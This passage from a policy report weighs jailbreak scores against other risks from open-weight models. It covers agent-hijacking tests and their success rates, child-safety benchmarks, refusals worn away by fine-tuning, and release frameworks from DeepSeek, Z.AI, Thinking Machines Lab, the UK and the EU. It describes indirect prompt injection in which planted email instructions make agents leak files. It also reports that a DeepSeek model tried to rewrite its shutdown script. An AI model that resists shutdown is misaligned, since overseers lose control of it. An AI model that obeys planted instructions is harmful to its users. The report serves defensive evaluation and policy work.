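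The NCSC thinks these attacks are faster and more persistent but exploit no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards automated attacks, which had reached several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October.

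| Case | Models | Apparent route |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hosted Claude | Jailbreak |
| Attacker in Zhuhai, 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek, through its API | A more permissive model, perhaps with a jailbreak |
| ARTEX attacks, 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek Flash | A permissive model and a claim to be testing security |
| Attacks seen by the NCSC, 2026 | Open models and resold access to hosted ones | Mixed |

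Refusal removal isn't prominent in any of these cases, as the cost formula predicts when a jailbreak or a plausible excuse takes only minutes. These attackers had little need for modified copies, so their cases aren't evidence that attackers can't or won't use them. People who make child sexual abuse images already do.

### Misuse that leaves no record

Investigators are also more likely to find some routes than others, because a provider can study what happens on its own service but not on anyone else's. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, and adds that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. Anthropic's figures therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

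The other evidence depends heavily on attackers' mistakes and on what they leave on servers that investigators can reach. Unit 42 learned about the attacker in Zhuhai from an exposed directory, and Vehent notes that the security company CrowdStrike identified ARTEX from files on the attackers' infrastructure. Someone who runs a modified copy on a private machine may leave no such traces. It is also unclear how many ARTEX users called DeepSeek's hosted service and how many ran the downloaded weights. This matters because, as Vehent warns, account bans stop working once attackers run the models themselves.

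A better test would require an open-weight model that was much harder to jailbreak than to replace with a modified copy. If attackers then switched to modified copies within a few weeks, the cost formula would be about right. If many of them gave up or stayed with weaker models, jailbreak resistance would deserve more weight in release decisions than the formula gives it. The open-weight models that attackers favour today are too easy to jailbreak for this test.

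## Harms where the attacker does not control the model

A person who wants help with a crime can modify an open-weight model or switch to another one. But a thief who hides instructions in an email can't modify the AI agent that reads it, and a lonely 12-year-old won't look for a modified copy. Both encounter the model as a company deployed it, so how it responds to ordinary text matters even when its weights are public.

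| Case | Who causes or suffers the harm | What they have access to | Most useful test | Who should act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | An outsider who attacks the user | Emails, files or web pages that the agent reads | Planted instructions tailored to the model | The company building the agent |
| Abusive customers | A user of a public product | The product's text box | Jailbreaks tried on the finished product | The company running the product |
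| Vulnerable users | A child or a person in distress | An ordinary conversation | Realistic messages with no jailbreak | That company and the model's developer |
| Harmless retraining | A company adapting the model, and its users | The weights, with no bad intent | The original tests, repeated on the adapted version | The company that adapted it |

### How attackers hijack agents

Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent acts against its user. An agent typically receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as a single input, and nothing in that input reliably separates commands from data. For example, an employee might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, and the agent might obey an instruction in a stranger's message to send the employee's files to an outside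 address.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how to test whether an agent can be hijacked. Testers give an agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace, hide a malicious instruction in data it will come across, and check whether the agent carries out the instruction.

In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 followed malicious instructions 12 times as often, on average, as the US frontier models it tested. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials, according to NIST. The ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked, but Ticong reports that in one of them, DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. Providers' filters may have helped the hosted US models, as in CAISI's jailbreak comparison.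 But a company that rents one of those models would probably get the filters too, so the comparison is still useful to it.

A jailbreak score is a poor substitute for a hijacking test. Jailbreak tests treat the user as the attacker and check whether the model produces harmful text. In a hijacking, someone else plants an instruction that turns the model against the user, and that instruction may look innocent. AI agents routinely forward emails and open files, and these actions are harmful only when the wrong person requests them. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents could still send a company's accounts to a stranger.

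The attacker also can't get around refusals simply by altering the model, because changing a private copy doesn't affect the victim's agent. But open weights probably do help an attacker who knows which model the victim uses, and who can then practise on an identical copy without a provider noticing.

Attackers can succeed much more often after practising against a model. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a hosted model that had resisted earlier attacks well. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%, on tasks that the testers had not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings.

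Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so some tasks were evidently much harder than others. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately. Sending a harmless email to a stranger matters much less than running a malicious program, but an average gives them equal weight.

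### Choosing a model for an agent

Open-weight models can do well on these tests. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents. For each model, CAISI used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack on another set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, although CAISI ran it from downloaded weights without added safeguards.

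CAISI then used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so the ranking is less certain. CAISI also warns that hosted versions of the same models might give different results.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both hosted models.

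The researchers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The attacks succeeded most often against the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B, at 53%, but Amazon's hosted Nova 1 Premier had a rate of 51%. Open-weight models were generally less resistant, but a company can't infer a particular model's resistance from whether its weights are public. General ability was not a reliable guide either, because its correlation with attack success was weak and, with so few models, could have been due to chance.

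Even a rate of 0.5% is a problem for an agent that reads thousands of messages. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 140 different messages, or after eight at a rate of 8.5%. Real attackers would probably succeed less often than the competitors, who could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition, co-wrote the paper, though competitors saw the models only under random names.

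CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparisons to people choosing a model for an agent. But competitors hijacked every model at least once, so the choice of model can't be the only protection. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. For example, requiring a person's approval before an agent sends anything makes the agent safer, whichever model it uses.

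### Abusive customers

Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Because these customers can't change the weights, jailbreak scores are relevant to them.

Some abuse mainly hurts the company that deploys the model. A customer might get a retailer's chatbot to write racist insults and post the screenshots. Preventing this protects the retailer even if the customer could get the same text elsewhere. If the customer wants help with fraud, blocking the request stops the retailer's chatbot from assisting, but the customer may just use another model.

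Hosting an open-weight model adds little protection by itself, as FAR.AI's attacks through DeepSeek's own API showed. Struppek and colleagues say those attacks required no advanced machine-learning expertise, so a company that offers DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its own website should assume that its customers can attack the model just as successfully, unless the company adds effective filters.

If a filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the share of harmful requests that get through is

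*m* × *f*

where *m* is the share that the model answers and *f* is the share of those answers that the filter misses. With a filter that misses 10%, a model that answers 90% of jailbroken requests lets through 9%, and one that answers 10% lets through 1%. In practice, a disguise that fools the model may fool the filter too, so the company should test the finished product and not multiply two published figures.

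F5, which sells security products, publishes an index that scores models on their resistance to jailbreaks and planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 led with 93, the open-weight MiniMax-M2 scored about 80, and various Qwen models scored in the 60s and 70s. F5 advises companies to consider a score together with the exact model version, the test date, the intended use and any other protections. It also advises them to test both hosted and open-weight models, because neither type is reliably safer.

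### Children and people in distress

When a child tells a chatbot about a bad day, the risk of harm depends mostly on how the model answers sincere messages by default. Its jailbreak resistance hardly matters because the child isn't attacking it.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children. Some prompts imitate a child confiding in the model, and others imitate someone who wants to exploit a child. An answer fails if it makes the harm easier or deepens an unhealthy relationship with the model. Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 failed 58.0% of the time, although both are closed models. Kimi K2 Thinking, the only open-weight model tested, failed more than 30% of the time.

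In one prompt, a child wrote that their parents took away their phone after finding out about an AI friend. Kimi K2 Thinking replied that it would be waiting on library computers and school tablets. A standard jailbreak test would probably miss this failure because the child didn't ask for anything forbidden.

The overall failure rate can mislead a company that makes a product for children, since only four of the 12 risk categories concern the child's own use. GPT-5.4's overall rate was high partly because it helped would-be abusers, while Grok 4.1 was especially weak on emotional dependency and mental illness. Even Claude Fable 5 failed on 26% of the prompts in which a child used it as a substitute therapist.

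The test is also limited to invented English prompts and a single reply to each. Three language models graded the replies, and an Anthropic model carried 70% of the weight, which raises the possibility of bias because another Anthropic model ranked first. Still, the combined grades agreed with parents' judgements about as well as parents agreed with one another.

A model that refused every prompt with the same short apology would score almost perfectly on a jailbreak resistance test. That reply may be acceptable for an abuser's request, but it is a poor one for a child in distress. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) argues that a vague refusal may lead a child to keep asking, and that a clear warning with advice to talk to an adult may work better. It therefore rates responses on a six-level scale rather than only as refusal or compliance.

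Companies can improve considerably on a model's default behavior. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Hints that the user was a child raised safety scores by 8.6 to 46.8%, and stating the child's age raised them by a further 9.9 to 30.4%. A company running a homework app knows its users' ages and can easily give the model that information. It should also test long conversations, because answer quality fell by up to almost one point on a five-point scale in simulated ones.

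### Refusals that wear away

A jailbreak score describes the weights that were tested, and a company that retrains the model on its own documents changes those weights. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) measured how much training on harmless data can weaken refusals. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions, the share of harmful requests whose responses were graded most harmful rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

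Both models are now old, and the effect varies a lot with the data. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage to the safety of three small open-weight models, and that content filters flagged examples in some of the supposedly harmless sets used in earlier work. Harmless data designed to overcome refusals did far more damage. For models that process sound, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on specially selected harmless recordings raised jailbreak success from single digits to as much as 87%. These specially designed or selected datasets are close to worst cases. A company's own data will usually do less damage, but the company can't know how much less without testing.

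In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five specialised models that anyone can download and tried to repair them.

| Specialised version | General harmful requests answered | Harmful requests in its own field answered | Own field, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
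| Llama 2, law | 0% | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 71.8% | 7.0% |

The rates cover only the specialised versions, so they don't measure how much of the problem retraining caused. They show that a general test can falsely reassure a company. The medical version of Llama 2 refused all 100 general requests but answered more than a quarter of the harmful medical ones. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a collection of free repair tools, also warns that a single safety benchmark is an unreliable summary.

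The repair reverses the editing method that attackers use to remove refusals. Chhabra and colleagues take the pattern of internal activity behind refusals in the original model and strengthen it in the specialised one:

*W′* = *W* + *α* · *r* *rᵀ* *W̃*

Here *W* is a block of the specialised model's weights, *r* is the original model's refusal pattern, *W̃* is the part of *W* that is most active when the model answers harmful requests, and *α* sets the strength of the edit. Since the edit works through *W̃*, it should push the model strongly towards refusing harmful requests and hardly affect its responses to harmless ones. In a test with 1,000 harmless instructions, the share refused rose by at most 1.3 percentage points.

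The repair needs no further training, but it is incomplete. One automated jailbreak had succeeded against the five versions 31 to 66% of the time. After the repair, it succeeded at most 6% of the time against three of them, but still 43% and 47% of the time against the legal and financial versions of Llama 2. Both original models are small by current standards. Even so, access to the weights makes it possible for a company to restore refusals, as well as for an attacker to remove them.

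Companies may not know that they need to restore a retrained model's safeguards. According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), organisations can download a retrained model from a public site and reuse it without repeating the original safety training. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that adapts a model for a school app and doesn't realise that it has also removed the safeguards. They want developers to warn customers about this and share the tools needed to restore the safeguards.

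### Whether weak defaults should delay a release

The company deploying a model can do more about most of these harms than the developer deciding whether to publish it. The deploying company can choose a model that is harder to hijack, restrict what its agent may do, add filters, and retest after retraining. To do this well, it needs documentation from the developer, including hijacking results, scores for the model without filters, and a warning that retraining may invalidate both.

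Weak defaults are rarely a reason to withhold weights permanently. If the developer publishes a safer version of a model, a company that wants to protect its customers has a reason to switch to it, although a misuser will keep the old one. The developer can therefore still reduce these harms after release, at least where companies update. A short delay is reasonable if testing finds a serious flaw that the developer can fix in a few weeks.

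Marginal risk here also depends on which model the new one replaces. A criminal looks for the most helpful model available, so a slightly less helpful one adds little risk, but a child uses whatever model is in the app. If a new model replaces a safer one there, the child is worse off, no matter how many less safe models already exist. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab had Handshake AI, the company behind CAREBench, test it for harms related to suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. For these harms, Inkling is best compared with the models it would probably replace, and comparing it with the worst open-weight model already available is less informative.

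The argument for a minimum standard is that small weaknesses add up across millions of deployments. Suppose children have 10 million conversations as risky as those in CAREBench, half of them in products whose filters catch 90% of bad answers. Children would receive 1.65 million bad answers from a model that fails 30% of the time, and 165,000 from one that fails 3% of the time. If every product had the filter, they would still receive 300,000 from the weaker model. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a better default can do more good than persuading every company to add a filter.

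The main objection is that companies can add their own protection and know their users better than the developer does. A hospital may need frank answers to questions about overdoses that a homework app should handle very differently, and a strict standard for every model could make some of them useless to professionals. This is a good argument against requiring the same refusals everywhere, but it is less convincing for hijacking, because hardly any legitimate user wants an agent that obeys strangers. It also assumes that a competent company stands between the model and the user, which isn't the case when a teenager runs a model on a home computer or a small firm copies the default settings.

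A standard might also encourage companies to use agents. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* reports that many organisations cite the lack of strong security standards as a reason to delay or abandon plans to adopt them. A modest standard could require developers to publish test results for hijacking and for conversations with vulnerable users, and to fix severe failures before release. It should also cover closed models, because they had the worst results in both the hijacking competition and CAREBench.

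## What developers and governments ask for before a release

In 2026, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Thinking Machines Lab all published accounts of how to decide whether to release a model's weights. None treats a low jailbreak score as sufficient for release, but they differ on whether testers must alter the model before testing it. British government researchers want developers to test altered models, while the main European duty is worded too broadly to establish whether they must.

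### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. The next day, 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the document had disappeared from the company's website and showed screenshots of the page from both days. A later ChinaTechNews article still described the policy as current. DeepSeek may have withdrawn it or taken it down for revision.

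DeepSeek's AI risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. DeepSeek grades a model separately in each area and ignores its overall ranking, so a model with ordinary average scores can still get the strictest treatment for cyberattacks, for example. The grade depends on how the model compares with two groups of existing models (程, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 2026; Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, 2026).

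| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessments |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin, and the committee's approval |

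A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after safeguards with outcomes that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company takes these red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework has five sets of red lines because it treats chemical and biological risks separately. Each red line depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do.

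The levels are relative to other models, so a model's level can fall without the model changing. Suppose DeepSeek graded hacking ability only by ExploitBench and had a model that scored 50%. In July 2026, the best open-weight score was Kimi K3's 32.2% and the leading US models scored 76.2%, so DeepSeek's model would have been at L2. After GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in August, DeepSeek's model would have been at L1 and no longer needed a red-line analysis.

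This makes sense if the only question is what one more release adds, but risk can still build up in small steps, because each developer's release can move the next developer's model down a level. 程 reports that DeepSeek will record a release's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of each harm. Recording the cumulative contribution should make this buildup harder to overlook, but it doesn't limit the total risk. A simple improvement would be to require the red-line analysis at L1 as well, at least for the worst harms.

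DeepSeek can still stop a release at any level if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), it may then pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

### What testing without guardrails leaves in place

DeepSeek requires what it calls guardrail-free testing for every model it considers publishing. Testers switch off the service-layer protections to approximate what outsiders will have once they download the weights (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). None of the accounts by 赵, 程 and ChinaTechNews mentions also removing the model's trained refusals.

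DeepSeek's own vocabulary also suggests the narrower test. According to 程, the policy distinguishes safety trained into the model from external guardrails around the service. Testing without guardrails would then mean removing the external guardrails but leaving the trained refusals in place.

| Version tested | Service filters | Trained refusals | Whose use it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | On | On | DeepSeek's own customers |
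| Guardrail-free, as press accounts describe it | Off | On | People who run the download unaltered |
| Worst-case test | Off | Removed | People who alter the model or find a modified copy |

Testing a model without guardrails gives a good indication of what will happen in the first hours after release and in products that use the model unaltered, but it doesn't reliably show what a determined misuser could get from the model a week later.

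The difference could change a model's level, because DeepSeek sets the level by measuring ability, and a refusal can look like a lack of ability, as it did when the released gpt-oss scored zero on questions about biological threats. If DeepSeek tested a similar model with its refusals in place, it might put the model at L1 and never do the red-line analysis. Better refusal training would then make a dangerous model easier to publish. Testers can avoid this by using harmless questions that models rarely refuse, or by removing the refusals from both the new model and the models they compare it with.

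Prompt-level results, which testers get just by sending text to an unaltered model, could also influence DeepSeek's decision in other ways. 赵 lists three questions the company asks in each risk area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that release channel reduce the risk enough. A jailbreak score is relevant to the second and third questions, which is reasonable for a hosted service.

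Liu reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. This distinction is useful for assessing loss of control, where the worry is what a model does without anyone intending harm. For example, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model often tried to rewrite its shutdown script. Testing a model with its refusals removed might obscure how ordinary copies behave. But someone planning a cyberattack can retrain a reluctant model once its weights are published, so the model's original tendencies offer little protection.

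The answer to the third question depends on which safeguards DeepSeek counts. At L2 it gives priority to measures that still work after release. Trained refusals come with the weights, so the company could count them, although others can remove them for a few dollars. Data filtering fits the description much better. DeepSeek could settle this by requiring testers to remove refusals before measuring any ability that a deliberate misuser would want.

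### Who approves a DeepSeek release

The ethics committee must approve publication of any L2 or L3 model's weights. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may also invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews also reports that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases.

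The people deciding whether the company may release its best product still work for it. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and it hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. Judgement has some advantages, because a fixed score on a public benchmark goes out of date and developers can train for it. But outsiders can't check the margin without seeing the analysis, and the people who set it may be more lenient when a rival has just released a better model.

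The model card that accompanies each release may help readers interpret a low score. 程 reports that the card will confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model, list the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any from outside testers) and give the reasons for the decision. If the summary states what testers did to the model before testing it, readers will at least know whether a low score reflects a lack of knowledge, refusal or a filter.

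DeepSeek also commissioned an outside evaluator, Concordia AI, to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia AI published the results on November 25. Concordia AI also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses. Its assessment is better than no outside testing, but a second evaluator that had no role in writing the red lines would make the results more convincing.

观察者网 reports that two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, recently said they will limit the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to reduce the risk of publishing weights. Moonshot tried something similar by removing security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Jailbreak tests can't confirm that such a measure worked, because they can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that refuses to use it.

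### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Concordia AI and Z.AI are much clearer about modification in their November 2026 framework. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing with harmful retraining a necessary step before an open-weight release. No jailbreak score would satisfy this requirement, however good the jailbreaks were. Tse and colleagues also want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal activity, and testers to try other changes, such as cutting out parts of the model, compressing it, merging it with another model or training a second model on its answers.

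They judge the results against four factors. The first three are the same ones that DeepSeek's red lines use: the deployment environment (*E*), the threat source (*T*) and the enabling capability (*C*). The fourth is society's resilience (*R*), which includes good computer security and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. In rough notation, a release is too risky when

exposure(*E*, *T*, *C*) > *R*

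This is a way of organising a judgement, since none of the four has a unit. Tse and colleagues advise against setting a separate pass mark for each. Their one firm conclusion is that an open-weight model should cross a risk threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Publishing the weights makes the environment more permissive and adds people who can alter the model, so the same ability creates more exposure.

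Resilience is a valuable addition because it can change after testing ends. If software makers halve the time they take to ship security fixes, a model that was too risky in January might be acceptable in June with the same test results. But resilience also gives developers an easy excuse, since they can always claim that society will adapt. A developer that relies on resilience should therefore point to defences that already exist.

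The framework's green, yellow and red zones depend on how much risk remains after safeguards, and therefore on how durable those safeguards are. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only safeguard that still applies after release. That overlooks data filtering, which they elsewhere rank among the most durable defences. They are right that refusals deserve little credit, and they ask developers to report wider uncertainty for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. In practice, safeguards can seldom bring a very capable model into the green zone. To get there, the model has to lack the dangerous ability or add little to what people can already get.

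Developers also have to repeat the affected tests after a material change to the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the way they release it. A change in release method is especially relevant to jailbreak scores. A company that tested a model for its API can't simply reuse the results if it later decides to publish the weights.

The framework gives weaker guidance on how much testing a model needs. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the closed frontier, standard testing for those that match it, and simplified testing for those well below it. They don't define "well below". Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the leading US models on ExploitBench, so a developer might have classed a similar model as well below the frontier and tested it lightly. DeepSeek's rule would have put the same model at L2, because it was better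 than any earlier open-weight model. DeepSeek's rule seems safer here, since attackers can't use the full ability of a well-protected hosted model.

The two documents also cover different harms. DeepSeek tests for loss of control, but Tse and colleagues leave it out because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They plan to add it if such evidence appears.

### GLM-5.3 and the limits of staged release

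Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in August, three months before the framework appeared. Tse and colleagues present the model's staged release as an example of good practice.

Because Z.AI released the model in stages, vetted security partners had about two weeks with it, and Z.AI could have stopped the release if they had found something alarming. This is an advantage over publishing everything on the first day.

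But a staged release that ends with public weights gives the public the same model as an immediate release would. The framework reserves full release for green-zone models, so a yellow-zone model that goes through the stages unchanged qualifies only if something else moves it into the green zone, such as tests showing that the risk was lower than it looked or defenders repairing the flaws it could exploit. Without such a change, the stages only postpone the risk.

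It is hard to tell whether GLM-5.3 met this standard. Tse and colleagues don't give its zone or say what result would have stopped Z.AI from releasing it. The model's weak refusals were a poor reason to withhold the weights, but its jump in hacking ability was a much better reason to delay the release longer. Z.AI also helped write the framework that praises its release, so an outside account of what the vetted partners found would be more persuasive.

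### How Thinking Machines Lab assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab gave a fuller account of how it tested Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company focused mainly on marginal risk.

Thinking Machines Lab ran three groups of internal tests. The first covered weapons and hacking, and checked what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of misuse, including direct requests for harmful content and how the models behaved when they could use tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The pairs are a sensible precaution, because a model that refuses everything would do well on the harmful prompts but fail on the harmless ones.

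Inkling's results in all three groups were in line with those of other open-weight models. This is relevant evidence that its marginal risk for deliberate misuse is low. But matching those models is a rather low standard for refusals, because FAR.AI easily jailbroke the leading ones.

Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release:

| Tester | Subject | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|
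| Scale AI | Breaches of the company's own rules for the model | Products that use the unaltered model |
| Handshake AI | Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety | Vulnerable users |
| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities | Deliberate misuse |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested | Loss of control |

This division suits an open-weight model well, because each tester examined a different way harm could arise. Scale AI and Handshake AI could learn a lot from the model as released. Apollo Research also needed to see the model's own behaviour, including whether it could tell a test from real use. The company added its retraining study for weapons and hacking.

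Thinking Machines Lab also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, because the model handles images and audio and was designed for customers to adapt. A model that knows no more than its rivals can still add risk if it is cheaper to retrain or can read a photograph of a laboratory set-up. The company therefore considers it important, but not sufficient, to find that a model has no greater dangerous abilities than existing models. Considering ease of use as well is a better test of marginal risk than comparing benchmark scores alone.

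The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk and published its explanation after the release. Publishing afterward is understandable for a model behind the frontier. For a more capable model, publishing the assessment a few weeks before the weights would give outsiders time to find mistakes while the developer could still act on them.

### British guidance

Of the government documents, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* addresses testing with prompts most directly. The institute published it in August 2025 as non-binding advice. It considers input-output testing useful but unable to measure risks that involve changes to the model, and calls worst-case testing with harmful retraining a crucial step for open-weight releases.

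The institute's safeguards researchers also gave their best-guess ratings of methods for managing these risks. They rated two among the most important: filtering the training data to reduce the risks, and audits with full access to the model to measure them. They had less confidence in training a finished model to resist tampering, because a few dozen examples could undo the methods of the time within minutes.

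They still saw some value in protections that are easy to remove. A content filter published alongside a model can prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misusers and give companies something to build on. A jailbreak test of the model and filter together is the right test for these purposes. The institute also suggests replacing a risky model with a safer version and halting downloads of the old one, which can slow the old model's spread.

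The advice is more than a year old, but later evidence has mostly supported it. The institute preferred filtering partly because of its own work on the Deep Ignorance experiment, which remains the best public evidence for that method. The advice is less helpful for cybersecurity, where Moonshot's attempt at filtering had little effect.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, even if the models have an open licence. Tse and colleagues summarise the accompanying code of practice as requiring these developers to evaluate their models, test them adversarially, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act itself imposes these duties.

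"Adversarial testing" could mean trying 30 jailbreaks or spending a month retraining the weights. Testing only jailbreaks might be adequate for a hosted model, but it would miss the easiest attack on an open-weight model, so a developer that wants to identify the systemic risk has to test retraining as well. Regulators could make this clear by asking for separate results for the released model, the model without refusals and the model after harmful retraining.

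Reporting incidents is also harder for open-weight models, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies. 程 describes DeepSeek's plan to follow public reports and research and to accept complaints through published contacts. That would catch a widely reported attack, but probably not private use of a modified copy.

The code also covers people who change a model. A company takes on the duties of a general-purpose model provider if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals hardly affects generality or capabilities, but it could well affect systemic risk, which would make the person who posts a modified copy responsible for it. This would be difficult to enforce against an anonymous account, and Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

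European companies that use downloaded models have their own reasons to test them. ChinaTechNews notes that organisations subject to the Act may need to test DeepSeek's weights before using them in high-risk applications, since they won't have DeepSeek's full internal analysis. Jailbreak scores are useful for this purpose, as long as the company using the model tests its own finished product.

### The United States and China

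U.S. government testers have examined several open-weight models, but their results have not always come in time to affect a release, as the Kimi K3 assessment showed. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI treated prompt-level misuse results as only a lower bound.

An order like the June 2026 one against foreign use of Anthropic's newest models could stop a US developer from publishing weights, but only if officials acted before the release. To do that, they need worst-case results while the model is still private. They would learn little from a jailbreak score on the developer's website.

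China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has focused on what developers tell their users. Tse and colleagues report that the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, explain the risks and security duties that come with a downloaded model, and state which uses they prohibit. These measures should help companies that intend to use a model responsibly, but they won't hinder someone who has decided to ignore the terms.

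China's draft export controls of October 2026 exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases. The exemption depends on whether the technology is public, so a model's jailbreak score would not affect it.

### The requirements side by side

| Document | What testers examine | Is modification assumed? | What blocks the release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 (status uncertain) | Four risk areas, without service-layer safeguards | Not in the accounts by 赵 and 程 | Unacceptable remaining risk or, at L3, no documented safety margin |
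| Framework by Tse and colleagues, November 2026 | The most that a well-resourced group could extract, and how durable the safeguards are | Yes | Crossing a red line, until the developer has evaluated the model again |
| Inkling assessment by Thinking Machines Lab, July 2026 | Internal tests, four outside testers and a retraining study | Yes | Material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models |
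| Advice from the UK AI Security Institute, August 2025 | Worst-case ability, with full access to the model | Yes | The developer decides |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | The phrase allows it but doesn't require it | The Act sets no jailbreak score |
| US and UK assessment of Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyberattack ability of the hosted model | No | The developer decides |
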